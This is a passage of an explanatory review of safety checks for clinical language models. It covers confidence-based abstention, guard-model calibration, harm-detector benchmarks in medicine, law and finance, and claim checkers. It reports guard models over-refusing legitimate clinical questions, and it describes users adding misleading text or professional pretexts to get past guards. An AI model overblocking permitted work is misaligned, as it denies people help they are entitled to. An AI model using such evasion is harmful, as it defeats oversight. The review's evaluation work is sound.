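In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested models' confidence on harmful errors. They gave 34 open models, from very small ones to some of the largest available, 200 text-only multiple-choice questions about radiology. Before any model ran, a radiologist labelled 289 of the 865 answer options high-risk, meaning that acting on them could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or serious mismanagement.

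An ordinary exam score counts all wrong answers equally, even when some are riskier than others. One question describes a newborn girl whose chest X-ray shows an underdeveloped right lung and an abnormal vessel running down beside the heart. The correct answer is scimitar syndrome, a malformation of the lung's veins. Two of the wrong options are high-risk because one would lead to an urgent surgical assessment and the other to a different operation. The third names an overlapping condition that would not change the baby's treatment.

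The models replied with a single letter, so they stated no confidence. Instead, the researchers drew 20 answers per question from most models, and three or five from three of the large ones, and measured how stable the answers were:

confidence = 1 − H / log(m + 1),

where H is the entropy of the votes and m is the number of options. The added 1 makes room for replies that contain no usable letter. On a question with four options, 20 identical votes give a confidence of 1.00, a split of 19 to 1 gives 0.88, and a split of 18 to 2 gives just under 0.80. A cutoff of 0.80 therefore requires at least 19 of the 20 votes to agree. The number describes stability under repeated sampling, so a confidence of 0.80 doesn't mean that the answer has an 80% chance of being right.

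Without reference material, the models answered 73.5% of the questions correctly on average. Their mean confidence was 94.9% on correct answers and 87.8% on high-risk errors. They made high-risk errors on 12.0% of questions, and high-risk errors with at least 80% confidence on 8.0%. A check that rejected answers below 80% confidence would therefore miss about two thirds of the high-risk errors. This fraction is approximate because Wind and colleagues counted high-risk errors on a single answer and the confident ones on the majority answer.

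Confidence still has some value here, since the check would stop the other third of the dangerous errors. If the errors above the cutoff have an average confidence of about 0.99, those below it must average about 0.65. Some dangerous errors are unstable guesses that repeated sampling exposes, but most are stable across samples.

Raising the confidence cutoff to 0.95, which requires all 20 of a model's answers to a question to match, reduced confident dangerous errors only from 8.0% to 7.5%. Across models and test conditions, higher accuracy also went with more confidence on the questions that the model got wrong, by about 0.4 percentage points for each extra point of accuracy.

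The absolute rates depend heavily on who judges the danger. A second radiologist, who had less experience and didn't see the first set of labels, called 69% of the options high-risk, while the first called 33% high-risk. The second radiologist agreed with 269 of the first's 289 high-risk labels but added many more. With the broader labels, more of the models' errors would have counted as high-risk.

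### The same cutoff with better and worse evidence

Hospitals usually connect a model to reference material. Wind and colleagues tried five ways of doing this, three of which used Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference. In one, the model received passages from a simple search. In another, software broke the question into parts, searched for each and wrote a report. The third filled the model's input with as much text as would fit. The fourth gave the model a short note in which the radiologist explained the right answer, and the fifth used the same note with one distracting sentence added.

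| What the model received | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous errors with confidence of at least 0.80 | Approximate share passing the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% | 67% |
| Passages from a simple search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% | 59% |
| Report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% | 78% |
| As much text as would fit | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% | 57% |
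| Radiologist's note | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 62% |
| Radiologist's note with a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% | 66% |

The radiologist's note cut high-risk errors by more than three quarters, but about 62% of those that remained would still pass the cutoff. The models' mean confidence in the remaining errors was 85.4%, close to the 87.8% without the note, so these errors were not much easier to spot.

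The note still reduced high-risk errors from 12.0% to 2.6% of questions without withholding any answers, whereas the cutoff alone would reduce them only to about 8%. No hospital could expect the full benefit, because the radiologist wrote the notes knowing the right answers. The result was also sensitive to the distracting sentence, which lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points but raised high-risk errors by about a third.

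The multi-step search results are the clearest reason for caution about relying on confidence. Models were more accurate with multi-step search than with simple search, but their rate of confident dangerous errors also rose, from 5.7% to 8.0%. Their mean confidence on high-risk errors reached 93.0%. One plausible reason is that every model received the same written report for a given question, in every repeated sample. If the report pointed to the wrong diagnosis, all 20 answers could follow it.

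Results on individual questions support this explanation. On a question about the brain, 29% of the models made a high-risk error without help, 12% with the simple search, and 91% with the report. On another question, the report reduced the share from 62% to zero. Agreement between samples shows that the model interprets the report consistently, but it is not evidence that the report is right.

Filling the input with text produced the lowest passing share, 57%, but this was only a small improvement. It also lowered mean confidence on correct answers from 94.9% to 91.6%, so the cutoff would probably withhold more of them too. The average response took 27 seconds instead of 18, with almost no gain in accuracy.

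### Repeated sampling and votes between models

Developers also try to improve answers by sampling a model repeatedly and taking the most common answer. Wind and colleagues tried this with eight models. Without reference material, the majority vote raised accuracy from 79.3% to 80.0% and lowered high-risk errors from 9.4% to 9.1%. The gains were similarly small with the simple search, and high-risk errors did not fall with the distracting note. Voting can correct an error that appears in a minority of samples, but most of the dangerous errors appeared in nearly all of them.

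Different models might make different mistakes, so the researchers also formed four groups of three models and took a majority vote within each. On average, the groups did slightly worse than their best member on accuracy, high-risk errors and confident dangerous errors. One group combined Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-R1, three large models from different companies. Without reference material, this group made high-risk errors on 15 of the 200 questions, compared with 11 for DeepSeek-R1 alone, because the two weaker models outvoted it.

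All three models in a group chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of questions on average, and on 6.5% when they had passages from the simple search. The group of large models with the search did so on 9.0%, or 18 questions. Each of those models was wrong on 12% to 15% of questions. If their mistakes had been independent, all three would have been wrong together on about 0.25% of questions, or less than one of the 200, and would have chosen the same wrong option even less often. The shared search results probably contributed, but the same group also agreed on a wrong option 14 times without them, when about one would be expected if their mistakes were independent.

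A system that abstained whenever these three models disagreed would miss many of their errors. Without reference material, the majority answer was wrong on 29 questions, and all three models agreed on about half of those wrong answers. With the search, the majority was wrong on 26 questions, and all three agreed on about two thirds of those.

The researchers also computed a confidence score for each group by averaging, across its three members, the share of samples that gave the member's most common answer. In the group of large models, every high-risk error scored above 0.80, with or without the search, so a cutoff at 0.80 would have stopped none of them.

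The dangerous errors were also concentrated in a few questions. On each of the 15 worst questions, more than half of the 34 models made a high-risk error. On the worst one, all 34 were wrong and 33 chose a high-risk option. For these questions, a second general-purpose model is a poor substitute for a check that uses different information.

### Abstention that follows the prompt

So far, software outside the model has decided whether to withhold an answer. A simpler design lets the model decide. Machcha and colleagues tested this with MedAbstain, a set of about 2,000 medical exam questions in four versions. They added an option to abstain to some versions. In others, they had GPT-4.1-mini find and remove the fact most important for reaching the answer, as might happen when a patient leaves something out. A key fact was also missing in the case of the new patient whose records gave a methotrexate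 dose without a schedule.

Human annotators reviewed a sample of the altered questions along with answers from Alibaba's Qwen models, and judged that abstaining was the right response in 38 of 49 cases. The models abstained in only 5 of those 38, and in 2 of the other 11. Because the sample is small, the true rate at which the models abstain when they should could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 27%, but even 27% is low for a clinical safeguard.

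The instructions may explain part of the result. The basic prompt told models that only one option was correct and asked them to make their "best effort" to select it, which discourages abstaining. The table shows how much the prompt affected the share of questions on which two Qwen models abstained in a question bank called AMBOSS.

| Model and prompt | Complete questions | Key fact removed |
|---|---|---|
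| Qwen2.5-7B, basic prompt | 36.7% | 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning | 56.4% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, basic prompt with four worked examples | 13.9% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, basic prompt | 23.7% | 31.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, basic prompt with four worked examples | 2.6% | 15.1% |

Removing the most important fact from questions raised Qwen2.5-7B's abstention rate by about 9 percentage points. Asking it to reason step by step, in a prompt that also dropped the words "best effort", raised the rate on complete questions by about 20 points. Worked examples lowered the rate, probably because abstaining was never the right answer in the examples for complete questions. Qwen2.5-7B was one of two unusually sensitive models, and the typical change across all models was small. Some models hardly abstained at all, and Llama 3.2 3B never did with the basic prompt, whether or not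 the key fact was included.

This kind of abstention still gives some indication of which questions a model would get wrong. On complete AMBOSS questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 45% of the time when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it was right on 54% of the questions it answered. It declined harder questions more often than easy ones, but how many it declined depended largely on the wording.

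The prompt also affected confidence measured from outside the model. Machcha and colleagues measured it by the size of the conformal prediction set, the list of options that the method can't rule out. In general, adding an option to abstain enlarged the sets more than removing a key fact did. For Microsoft's phi-4, the average set grew from 3.3 options to 4.2 with the option to abstain and to 3.9 with the fact removed. Part of the first increase occurs because the set can include one more option. Even so, a hospital that calibrates a threshold with one prompt can't assume the threshold still holds after someone edits the prompt.

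### What better calibration could fix

These results suggest that confidence gives a useful warning when a safety-trained model departs from a practised refusal, as Llama 2 seems to have done, and when a model is guessing, so that its answers change from sample to sample. It gives little or no warning when a model has learned something false or read a misleading document, because its answers are then stable. The radiology results suggest that stable errors made up roughly two thirds of the high-risk errors.

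Better calibration would correct the level of confidence. Without reference material, the radiology models had a mean confidence of 92.9% and an accuracy of 73.5%. A developer could measure that gap and lower the scores to match. The correction would matter for any rule that compares expected harm with the loss from abstaining. Dangerous errors on which every sample agreed made up 7.5% of all questions, so they must have made up at least 7.5% of the answers with full agreement. If abstaining counts as a loss of 1, answering on full agreement is a bad choice once the severity of those errors exceeds about 13.

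However, lowering every score by the same rule doesn't change their order, so a correct answer and a dangerous one that each had 20 identical votes would still be tied.

Calibrating each topic separately could help more, because it can change how answers rank by confidence. Without reference material, the radiology models made high-risk errors on 31.3% of the questions involving nuclear medicine but on only 3.6% of those about the urinary and genital organs, so a unanimous vote should count for less in nuclear medicine. These rates are rough because the two groups had only 11 and 17 questions, and a hospital would need many more graded cases to set a separate threshold for each. Within a topic, dangerous and harmless answers with equal votes would still have the same confidence.

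Even perfect calibration also wouldn't show how severe an error would be. In the scimitar syndrome question, a perfectly calibrated model might assign its answer a 70% chance of being right. That figure is the same whether the remaining 30% falls on the harmless option or on the one that leads to the wrong operation. A system needs another source of information about consequences to tell these cases apart, which is the strongest argument for adding a harm detector.

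### Limits of multiple-choice tests

Multiple-choice questions make this research possible, because a radiologist can label every possible answer in advance and software can count agreement exactly. They also limit what the research shows about chat services, where a model writes freely. Such a model can invent a dose that no examiner thought of, or give the right diagnosis with a dangerous treatment. Its answers to the same question might agree on the drug but differ on the schedule, and a single score for the whole answer could hide that disagreement.

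The models in the radiology test could answer only with a letter, so they could not ask for a missing fact, recommend another scan or add a warning, any of which might make a wrong answer less harmful. Free-text answers could be more or less harmful than single letters, and the radiology results can't show which.

The rate of dangerous errors also depends on which wrong options the examiners wrote. Only 138 of the 200 radiology questions had a high-risk option. On those questions, the average rate of high-risk errors without reference material was about 17%, compared with 12% overall. Neither figure predicts how often a hospital's own patients would receive such an answer, because their questions have no list of options and come in a different mix.

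In March and April 2026, Wind and colleagues tested only models that anyone can download, and stronger models have appeared since. Newer models will probably make fewer errors of every kind, but there is less reason to expect them to have low confidence in the errors they still make. GPT-6 Sol, for instance, was highly confident in most of its wrong answers to medical exam questions.

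## Benchmark tests of harm detectors in specialist fields

A harm detector improves on a confidence check only if it recognises the harms that arise in the field where it is used. Detectors have scored close to perfect on one specialist test and no better than chance on another. Most of these tests also cover misuse rather than error.

### How a guard model reaches a verdict

Llama Guard and similar classifiers, known as guard models, are language models that work in much the same way. Their input combines an instruction, a list of policy categories and the conversation to assess. They then predict the next token, and their training has made "safe" and "unsafe" by far the most likely predictions.

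The probability behind the label comes from logits, the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, describe the usual conversion, which ignores every token except the two labels:

p(unsafe) = eᵘ / (eᵘ + eˢ),

where u is the logit for "unsafe" and s is the logit for "safe". If u is 3 points above s, the probability is 0.95. If it is 2 points below, the probability is 0.12, so a guard with a threshold of 0.5 would pass the text and one with a threshold of 0.1 would block it. The formula is the same whether the guard receives only the request or the request and the answer together.

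This probability measures how likely the text is to break the written policy, not how severe the harm would be. A guard can assign a probability of 99% to a mild insult and only 60% to a lethal dose, so a designer can't use its score as the severity term S in a rule that weighs expected harm against the loss from abstaining.

### Calibration of guard models

Liu and colleagues measured the calibration of nine guards on 12 public datasets. On requests, the average calibration error ranged from 14.4% for the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard to 28.5% for the first Llama Guard. On answers, it ranged from 11.4% to 28.0%. The researchers regard any error above 10% as poor.

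The most common fault was overconfidence. On one set of test requests, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence. This makes adjusting the threshold less useful than it seems. If a detector gives a harmful text a 2% chance of being unsafe, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 won't block it.

Calibration also depended on which model wrote the answers. Llama Guard's calibration error was 10.5% on answers from Llama 2 but 49.4% on answers from Solar, another open model. An operator who replaces the main model would therefore have to recalibrate the guard.

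Accurate labels didn't guarantee good probabilities either. On requests that attackers had altered to get past safeguards, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%. F1 combines recall (the share of harmful texts that the guard flags) with precision (the share of its flags that are correct), and is high only when both are.

Two simple methods can partly correct the guards' calibration. In temperature scaling, the developer uses labelled examples to choose a constant, then divides the logits by it. With a constant of 2, the text that scored 0.95 would score about 0.8. Temperature scaling worked better on answers than on requests, but it can't change the order of the scores or any verdict at a threshold of 0.5. Contextual calibration estimates the guard's overall bias towards one label and corrects for it. It needs no labelled examples and worked best on requests.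 All nine guards date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may be better calibrated.

### Deliberate harm in medicine

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests models and guards on MedHarm, a set of 1,100 dangerous medical queries. It has 110 queries in each of ten categories, such as covert poisoning, deliberate overdose and harm to pregnant women. Language models drafted the queries, and people with medical backgrounds removed weak ones and rewrote the rest. About 40% include a professional pretext, such as writing a toxicology report.

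The researchers first put the queries to 15 models without a guard, and another model, GPT-5 mini, judged the answers. The share with unsafe content ranged from 0.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 to 62.7% for a small medical model. Medical training often increased this share. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of the queries, but UltraMedical, a version that other developers had trained further on medical material, gave them to 61.2%. A hospital that uses a medical model may therefore need a guard more than a hospital that uses a general model.

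Li and colleagues then placed four guards in front of the models to screen requests. To measure false refusals, they also tested the guards on 1,000 questions from US medical licensing exams. Llama-Guard-3-1B stopped 98.6% of the harmful queries, while OpenAI's moderation endpoint stopped only 46.0%.

Some of the published figures conflict. The paper reports that Google's ShieldGemma-2B blocked 98.5% of queries, but its count of 1,044 blocked out of 1,100 is 94.9%. The main table puts false refusals at 7.4% for Llama-Guard-3-1B and 5.3% for ShieldGemma-2B, while the appendix puts them at 6.4% and 1.3%. ShieldGemma refuses fewer good questions in both versions, but the gap is 2.1 percentage points in the main table and 5.1 in the appendix.

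Even a false refusal rate of a few percent matters when malicious users are rare. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 requests to a hospital's chat service are meant to harm someone. At the rates in the main table, Llama-Guard-3-1B would stop nearly all ten of these and about 740 innocent ones, so only about one in 76 of the requests it stopped would be malicious. OpenAI's endpoint, with a false refusal rate of 0.2%, would stop about five of the ten and about 20 innocent requests.

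Exam questions are also easy to tell apart from harmful requests, because few of them resemble a request for poison. Li and colleagues' examples of harmless questions that Llama-Guard-3-1B wrongly blocked include one about drugs for breathing distress at the end of life and one about how intensive-care staff can prevent sedatives from suppressing a patient's breathing. A palliative or intensive care service would receive such questions every day, so its false refusal rate could be much higher than 7%.

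### What blocking did to helpful answers

MedHarm also measures safe helpfulness. An answer scores 1 if it leaves out the harmful details and still offers sound clinical guidance, such as a general safety principle and advice to see a doctor. Partly helpful answers score between 0 and 1. Scaled to 100, the average for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 96.2 without a guard and 1.3 with Llama-Guard-3-1B in front of it.

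The score collapsed because the guard let through only 15 of the 1,100 queries, or 1.4%, and every blocked query received a standard refusal with no guidance, which scored zero. That leaves 1.4% of 96.2, or 1.3. Much of the loss is therefore due to the wording of the refusal. An operator could recover some of it by adding the number of a poison centre or a crisis line, but a fixed message can't match an answer written for the particular question.

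In exchange, the guard cut this model's unsafe answers from 1.6% to 0.1%, or by about 16 answers. In front of OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical model with weak refusals, the same guard cut them from 61.8% to 0.1%, or by nearly 700 answers.

OpenAI's endpoint tended to miss the same dangerous requests as the models that already refused most of them. The endpoint blocked 46% of the queries, so it would have removed about 46% of each model's unsafe answers if its misses were unrelated to the model's. It removed a much smaller share for these models.

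| Model behind the endpoint | Unsafe answers without it | Unsafe answers with it | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.6% | 1.6% | None |
| Med-V1-L3B | 11.0% | 9.9% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20.7% | 18.5% | 11% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 38.9% | 22.9% | 41% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 61.8% | 34.0% | 45% |

This is probably because the endpoint mostly blocked blunt requests, which the better models would have refused anyway, while requests with a good pretext got past both the endpoint and the models.

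### Finance, law and education

In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guards in eight fields, including finance, law and education. They used language models to extract over 1,000 rules from more than 150 published policies, such as guidance from bar associations and financial regulators. For each rule in finance and law, a model wrote five malicious requests and five harmless ones, then reworded the malicious ones to sound well-intentioned. In education, the harmless examples are minimally edited versions of the harmful ones, so the two are hard to tell apart.

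Four of the guards, or closely related models, also appear in MedHarm. Where MedHarm gives conflicting figures, the table shows a range. The last column combines results from Poly-Guard's seven sets of legal rules or is derived from them.

| Guard | Harmful medical queries stopped | Medical exam questions stopped | Harmful finance requests flagged | Harmful law requests flagged | Harmless law requests flagged |
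|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-1B | 98.6% | 6.4–7.4% | 44.6% | 46.8% | about 48% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 94.9–98.5% | 1.3–5.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian, 3B | 96.6–97.5% | 3.8% | 86.0% | 74.3% | about 11% |
| OpenAI's endpoint | 46.0% | 0.1–0.2% | 9.1% | 4.8% | about 2% |

Only IBM's Granite Guardian did well in all three fields. Llama-Guard-3-1B, which was nearly perfect on dangerous medical queries, flagged harmful and harmless legal requests equally often. ShieldGemma-2B flagged no legal requests.

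Poly-Guard's main metric is F1, which can make a bad guard look better than it is. When half the requests are harmful, a guard that flags everything has a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 66.7%. Llama Guard 2 had an F1 of 62.2% in law, but it flagged 87% of the harmful requests and about 92% of the harmless ones, so its flags would not help a law firm tell the two apart.

ShieldGemma-2B's false positive rate of zero on several education subsets also needs careful interpretation, because a detector that flags almost nothing will rarely flag harmless text. It caught only 1.2% of the harmful education examples, and none in two of the three categories that came from the International Baccalaureate's rules.

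### Why results differ so much between tests

The policies explain part of the difference. *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an account of IBM's own guardrail system, describes ShieldGemma as a guard against content such as harassment, hate speech and violence. A question about covert poisoning is close to violence, but a request for help with a misleading court filing is not, even if it breaks a bar association's rules.

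The choice of harmless examples also affects how difficult a benchmark is. MedHarm contrasts examples about poisoning with harmless exam questions, and a guard could separate many of these by subject alone. Poly-Guard's harmless requests cover the same subjects as its harmful ones, so a guard has to detect the purpose of each request.

Some of the worst results may also come from the set-up. Kang and colleagues ran every guard with its default configuration. ShieldGemma-2B flagged every request, harmful or not, in four of the five cybersecurity subsets and none in the fifth. Llama-Guard-3-1B flagged between 44% and 53% of harmful examples in every field. Such uniform results could mean that the guards' instructions or output format didn't suit the test. A buyer can't assume that a published score, good or bad, will hold with different settings.

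Giving a guard the model's answer can also change the result. In cybersecurity and programming, most guards did better when they received the answer along with the request. In law, Granite Guardian did much worse. On requests based on the American Bar Association's rules, its recall fell from 70% to 3% when it also received the answer from OpenAI's o4-mini, while WildGuard's stayed at 55%. Some of these answers may have been harmless responses to malicious requests, in which case Granite Guardian was right to pass them. The test doesn't show whether this happened, because its labels are based on the requests rather than the answers.

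Users can also evade harm detectors deliberately. Kang and colleagues took harmful examples that five leading guards had all caught and added text designed to mislead the guards. On average, WildGuard then missed 20% of the altered examples and the 5B version of Granite Guardian missed 93%. An honest patient won't try this, so evasion matters much more for misuse than for error.

### Wrong answers that break no rule

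Developers train most guards to recognise content that breaks a policy, and the main tests measure the same skill. All ten of MedHarm's categories involve someone who intends harm. When Kang and colleagues extracted rules for finance and law, they told the model to look for "Adversarial Misuse Only" and to skip negligence. Neither the medical queries nor the finance and law requests test what happens when a sincere question gets a wrong answer.

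The draft that wrongly tells an arthritis patient to take methotrexate every day is polite and shows no harmful intent, so a guard could catch the error only if it had learned the correct dosing schedule. Many guards are small models, with one to eight billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), so they may have learned less about medicine than the model they check.

Poly-Guard's programming examples are the closest these benchmarks come to testing this. Some contain biased code, such as a hiring program that treats applicants differently by race, and others contain insecure code, with flaws an attacker could exploit. Biased code often has visible signs, such as a variable for ethnicity. Insecure code, like a wrong dose, can look entirely ordinary, and recognising it takes technical knowledge. The table shows how six guards performed when given both the request and the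 code.

| Guard | Biased code flagged | Insecure code flagged | Harmless examples flagged in the insecure-code test |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 87.9% | 13.9% | 0% |
| Aegis Defensive | 89.8% | 27.3% | 1.4% |
| Granite Guardian, 5B | 75.4% | 35.7% | 2.7% |
| LLM Guard, using GPT-4o | 43.2% | 29.7% | 2.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.3% | 56.4% | 28.3% |
| Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail | 19.7% | 71.1% | 60.0% |

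The three guards best at finding biased code missed between 64% and 86% of the insecure code. Bedrock Guardrail flagged the most insecure code, but it also flagged 60% of the harmless examples. Llama Guard 4 did somewhat better, flagging twice as much insecure code as harmless code. These results are from programming and may not apply to medicine, and it is unclear how many of the requests were innocent. Still, they support the suspicion that a guard can be good at detecting objectionable content but poor at detecting technical mistakes.

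Seo and colleagues designed a classifier for clinical chatbots that sorts each query into one of 21 classes, partly by whether a safe answer needs facts about the patient, medical references, information about the app or some combination. A small model trained on Korean queries put about 88% of test queries in the right class. A common mistake was to classify a question as general knowledge when it needed a medical source, such as a question about the outlook after liver cancer surgery. The chatbot would then answer without looking anything up. Even a perfect classifier of this kind only makes a good answer more likely, because it doesn't check the answer.

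### Comparing answers with sources

A claim checker examines the answer itself by dividing the draft into separate claims, searching a trusted reference for each one and deciding whether the reference supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't cover it. In the methotrexate draft, one claim would be that the patient should take the tablets daily. If the search finds the drug's official leaflet for arthritis, which specifies a weekly dose, the checker can flag the contradiction even if the model was confident and its wording polite.

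IBM's OneShield includes what DeLuca and colleagues call comparison detectors, which find leaked or copyrighted text and check facts against verified sources. They run at the same time as classifiers and a tool that finds personal data, so the user waits only as long as the slowest detector takes. DeLuca and colleagues warn that a safeguard built into the model it protects may have blind spots.

Claim checkers can also miss harmful answers. A search that returns a cancer protocol could lead the checker to approve the arthritis patient's daily dose. Because it looks for false claims, a checker can miss a dangerous omission, such as a missing warning. If the checker searches the same material as the main model, a misleading document can mislead both. For example, a checker that relied on the most misleading search report in Wind and colleagues' radiology experiment would probably have approved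 the models' errors.

Checkers are also more likely to wrongly flag long answers. If a checker wrongly rejects 2% of correct claims and its mistakes are independent, it will flag about 18% of correct answers that contain ten claims. A designer can reduce these errors by checking only claims that could injure someone, such as those about doses and drug combinations, but the system then needs a reliable way to identify them.

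Neither MedHarm nor Poly-Guard tests claim checkers, so the detection rates in those benchmarks don't apply to such tools. To test a claim checker, a hospital would need its own set of sincere questions, with wrong answers of known severity and correct answers on the same subjects.

### What a system can do after a flag

Blocking is the simplest response and suits clear misuse. For a sincere question, the operator has better options, and the right one depends on what the detector found.

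If a claim checker finds the wrong schedule, the system can give the main model the correct passage and ask it to rewrite the draft. The system then has to check the new draft too, and each extra attempt gives a wrong draft another chance to get through. If the detector catches 80% of wrong drafts, a single wrong draft has a 20% chance of getting through. If the model keeps making the same mistake, the system allows up to five attempts, and the detector's verdicts are independent, the chance that one gets through rises to 67%. A limit of one or two attempts, followed by a different response, avoids most of this risk.

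OneShield has a separate component, the policy manager, that chooses a response according to the risk and the organisation's rules. It can mask part of the text or add a warning. Masking works well for a name or phone number, but masking a wrong dose in a set of instructions may leave a patient unsure how much to take. Adding a warning leaves the wrong dose in place and relies on the reader to notice the warning.

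Asking for a missing fact is useful when the danger depends on the patient. Asking "Do you take this for arthritis or for cancer?" could settle the methotrexate case before the model drafts an answer. Seo and colleagues' classes similarly send some queries to patient records or medical references and others to a refusal or a disclaimer. Their small classifier took about 0.002 seconds per query, compared with about a second for GPT-4o, so a system could run it on every request with almost no delay.

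The system can also send the case to a person, which is the safest choice when the case is severe and uncertain and the reviewer has the time and expertise. But false flags quickly use up that time. Even at a false refusal rate of 1.3%, the lower figure for ShieldGemma-2B, a service that receives 10,000 innocent questions a day would send 130 for review.

Finally, the system can send the request to another model. In June 2026, Anthropic described safeguards for Claude Fable 5 that sent some requests to a weaker model. This makes sense for preventing misuse, since a weaker model is less able to help with dangerous tasks, but it makes less sense for preventing errors, since a weaker model is more likely to get a dose wrong. A flagged question about methotrexate should instead go to a model with better medical knowledge or access to the patient's records, and the new answer should pass through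 the same checks as the first.

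## Tests of systems that use both checks

Developers have begun to combine a confidence check and a harm detector in one system. Most tests compare the whole system with a model without safeguards or with a rival product, so they show roughly how much the safeguards can achieve together, but not much about what each check contributes.

### Five detectors with moving thresholds

*Improving LLM Reliability Through Hybrid Abstention and Adaptive Detection* (Sharma, Tapas and Patra, 2026) is the most direct attempt to combine the two checks. Its software wraps an existing model and decides whether to release each answer. It runs five detectors, each with its own threshold.

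| Detector | What it measures | Base threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Average of three scores, for keywords, sentiment and suspicious text patterns | 0.8 |
| Confidence | Weighted sum of three uncertainty measures | 0.7 |
| Knowledge boundary | Signs that the question is beyond what the model can know, such as recent dates | 0.6 |
| Context | Whether tone and formality suit the subject | 0.7 |
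| Repetition | Similarity to the model's recent answers | 0.9 |

The system withholds an answer if any of the first four scores falls below its threshold, or if the repetition score rises above 0.9. This is a veto, the simplest way to combine checks. What is new is that the thresholds move:

τ = τ_base + α × sensitivity(c) − β × trust(u),

where c is the subject, u is the user, and α and β set how strongly each one counts. Medical subjects add 0.15 to the threshold and financial ones add 0.12, while creative writing subtracts 0.10. The safety threshold is therefore 0.95 for a medical question and 0.70 for a short story, before any discount for a trusted user.

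Decision theory supports stricter checks for medical questions, since errors there tend to be more severe. Loosening the checks for trusted users is harder to justify. A user's record may help predict misuse, but it does not indicate whether the model will give the right dose. A patient who has asked sensible questions for a year would still get a looser check on an answer about methotrexate.

To save time, the detectors run in a cascade of four stages. The first searches for keywords and patterns, the second uses small classifiers, the third runs all five detectors, and the fourth is an optional, slower verification for high-stakes or ambiguous cases. Every stage can release or stop a request, and about 70% of requests go no further than the first. A polite question about methotrexate contains no suspicious words, so the first stage would probably release it before the system measured the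 model's confidence.

### Checking the formulas

The confidence score is

s = 0.4 × perplexity + 0.3 × entropy + 0.3 × variance.

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. It is 1 when the model is certain and, like entropy, rises as the model becomes less sure. The score therefore rises too, yet the system withholds answers with low scores.

As printed, the rule withholds answers when the model's confidence is highest and releases answers when it is low. If the model gives every token a probability of 1, perplexity is 1, entropy and variance are 0, and the score is 0.4. This is below the base threshold of 0.7, so the system withholds the answer. If the model gives equal probability to three tokens at every step, perplexity is 3, entropy is 1.10, and the score is about 1.53, so the system releases the answer. The paper mentions putting all the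 scores on comparable scales, and the software may reverse the sign at that point, but none of the printed formulas does so.

The reported drop in false refusals is also hard to reconcile with the thresholds. Sharma and colleagues compared their moving thresholds with a static version that used 0.6 for every detector. On medical prompts, the moving thresholds for the first four detectors should all be at least 0.75 before any discount for trust. If the system withholds whatever scores below the threshold, raising the threshold cannot reduce refusals, yet the reported false refusals on medical prompts fell from 15% to 2%. Large discounts for trusted users could explain this. The system could also withhold whatever scores above the threshold, but then the medical setting, which is described as stricter, would be more lenient.

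The system was also slower than predicted, averaging 42.78 milliseconds per request instead of 4.3. The paper's prediction was based on 70% of requests taking 1 millisecond, 20% taking 5, 8% taking 20 and 2% taking 50. Sending every request through all the detectors took 118.26 milliseconds, compared with the 20 assumed for that stage. If the requests that left early were as fast as predicted, about 35% must have gone on to the full set of detectors, instead of the expected 10%. The cascade was still about ten times as fast as a simulated set-up of Guardrails AI, an external product, which took 450 milliseconds.

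### What the results can support

In strict mode, the system caught every unsafe prompt in a set of 600 from a public collection of toxic text (recall 1.00), but half of the prompts it blocked were safe (precision 0.50). Sharma and colleagues present this mode as deliberately cautious. But if 300 of the 600 prompts were unsafe, a program that blocked everything would get the same scores. The share of safe prompts that got through would show whether the system did any better.

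With adaptive thresholds instead of static ones, precision rose from 0.75 to 0.95 and recall from 0.80 to 0.98, while false refusals fell from 15 to 3. If the false refusal figures are counts of prompts, the results fit a test with about 56 unsafe prompts. The static version would have caught 45 of these and the adaptive version 55, so the gain in recall would come from ten prompts.

The paper omits the result most needed to judge whether a harm detector adds anything to a confidence check. The methods section lists a system that used only uncertainty as one of four to compare, but the reported results include no figures for it. They compare the full system with the external product, the static thresholds and a version that had no cascade. The only detector tested on its own is the one for repetition, which stopped every runaway loop in long conversations. That is useful in a chatbot, but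 a wrong dose can cause harm even if it appears only once.

### Stop rules at an online pharmacy

The strongest evidence from daily work is older and concerns a narrower task. In *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe MEDIC, a system that suggests prescription directions to technicians at Amazon Pharmacy. When a pharmacy receives a prescription, a technician retypes the doctor's directions in plain language and a pharmacist checks them before the medicine goes out. An error the pharmacist catches and sends back is a near-miss. One dangerous error they describe is a technician typing "once daily" instead of "once weekly" on a methotrexate prescription.

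MEDIC first tidies the doctor's text with hundreds of rules based on pharmacists' knowledge. A small language model then picks out the parts of the direction, such as the verb, dose, route and frequency. The last stage assembles a standard sentence, filling gaps from a medication database where it can. At this point, any of five rules can stop the system from making a suggestion:

1. An extracted part conflicts with the database, as when the model reads "apply" but the medicine is a tablet.
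2. The model has found more than one value for the same part, such as two different doses.
3. There is a dose but no verb, for medicines that need one.
4. There is no frequency.
5. The medicine is a tablet or capsule and there is no dose.

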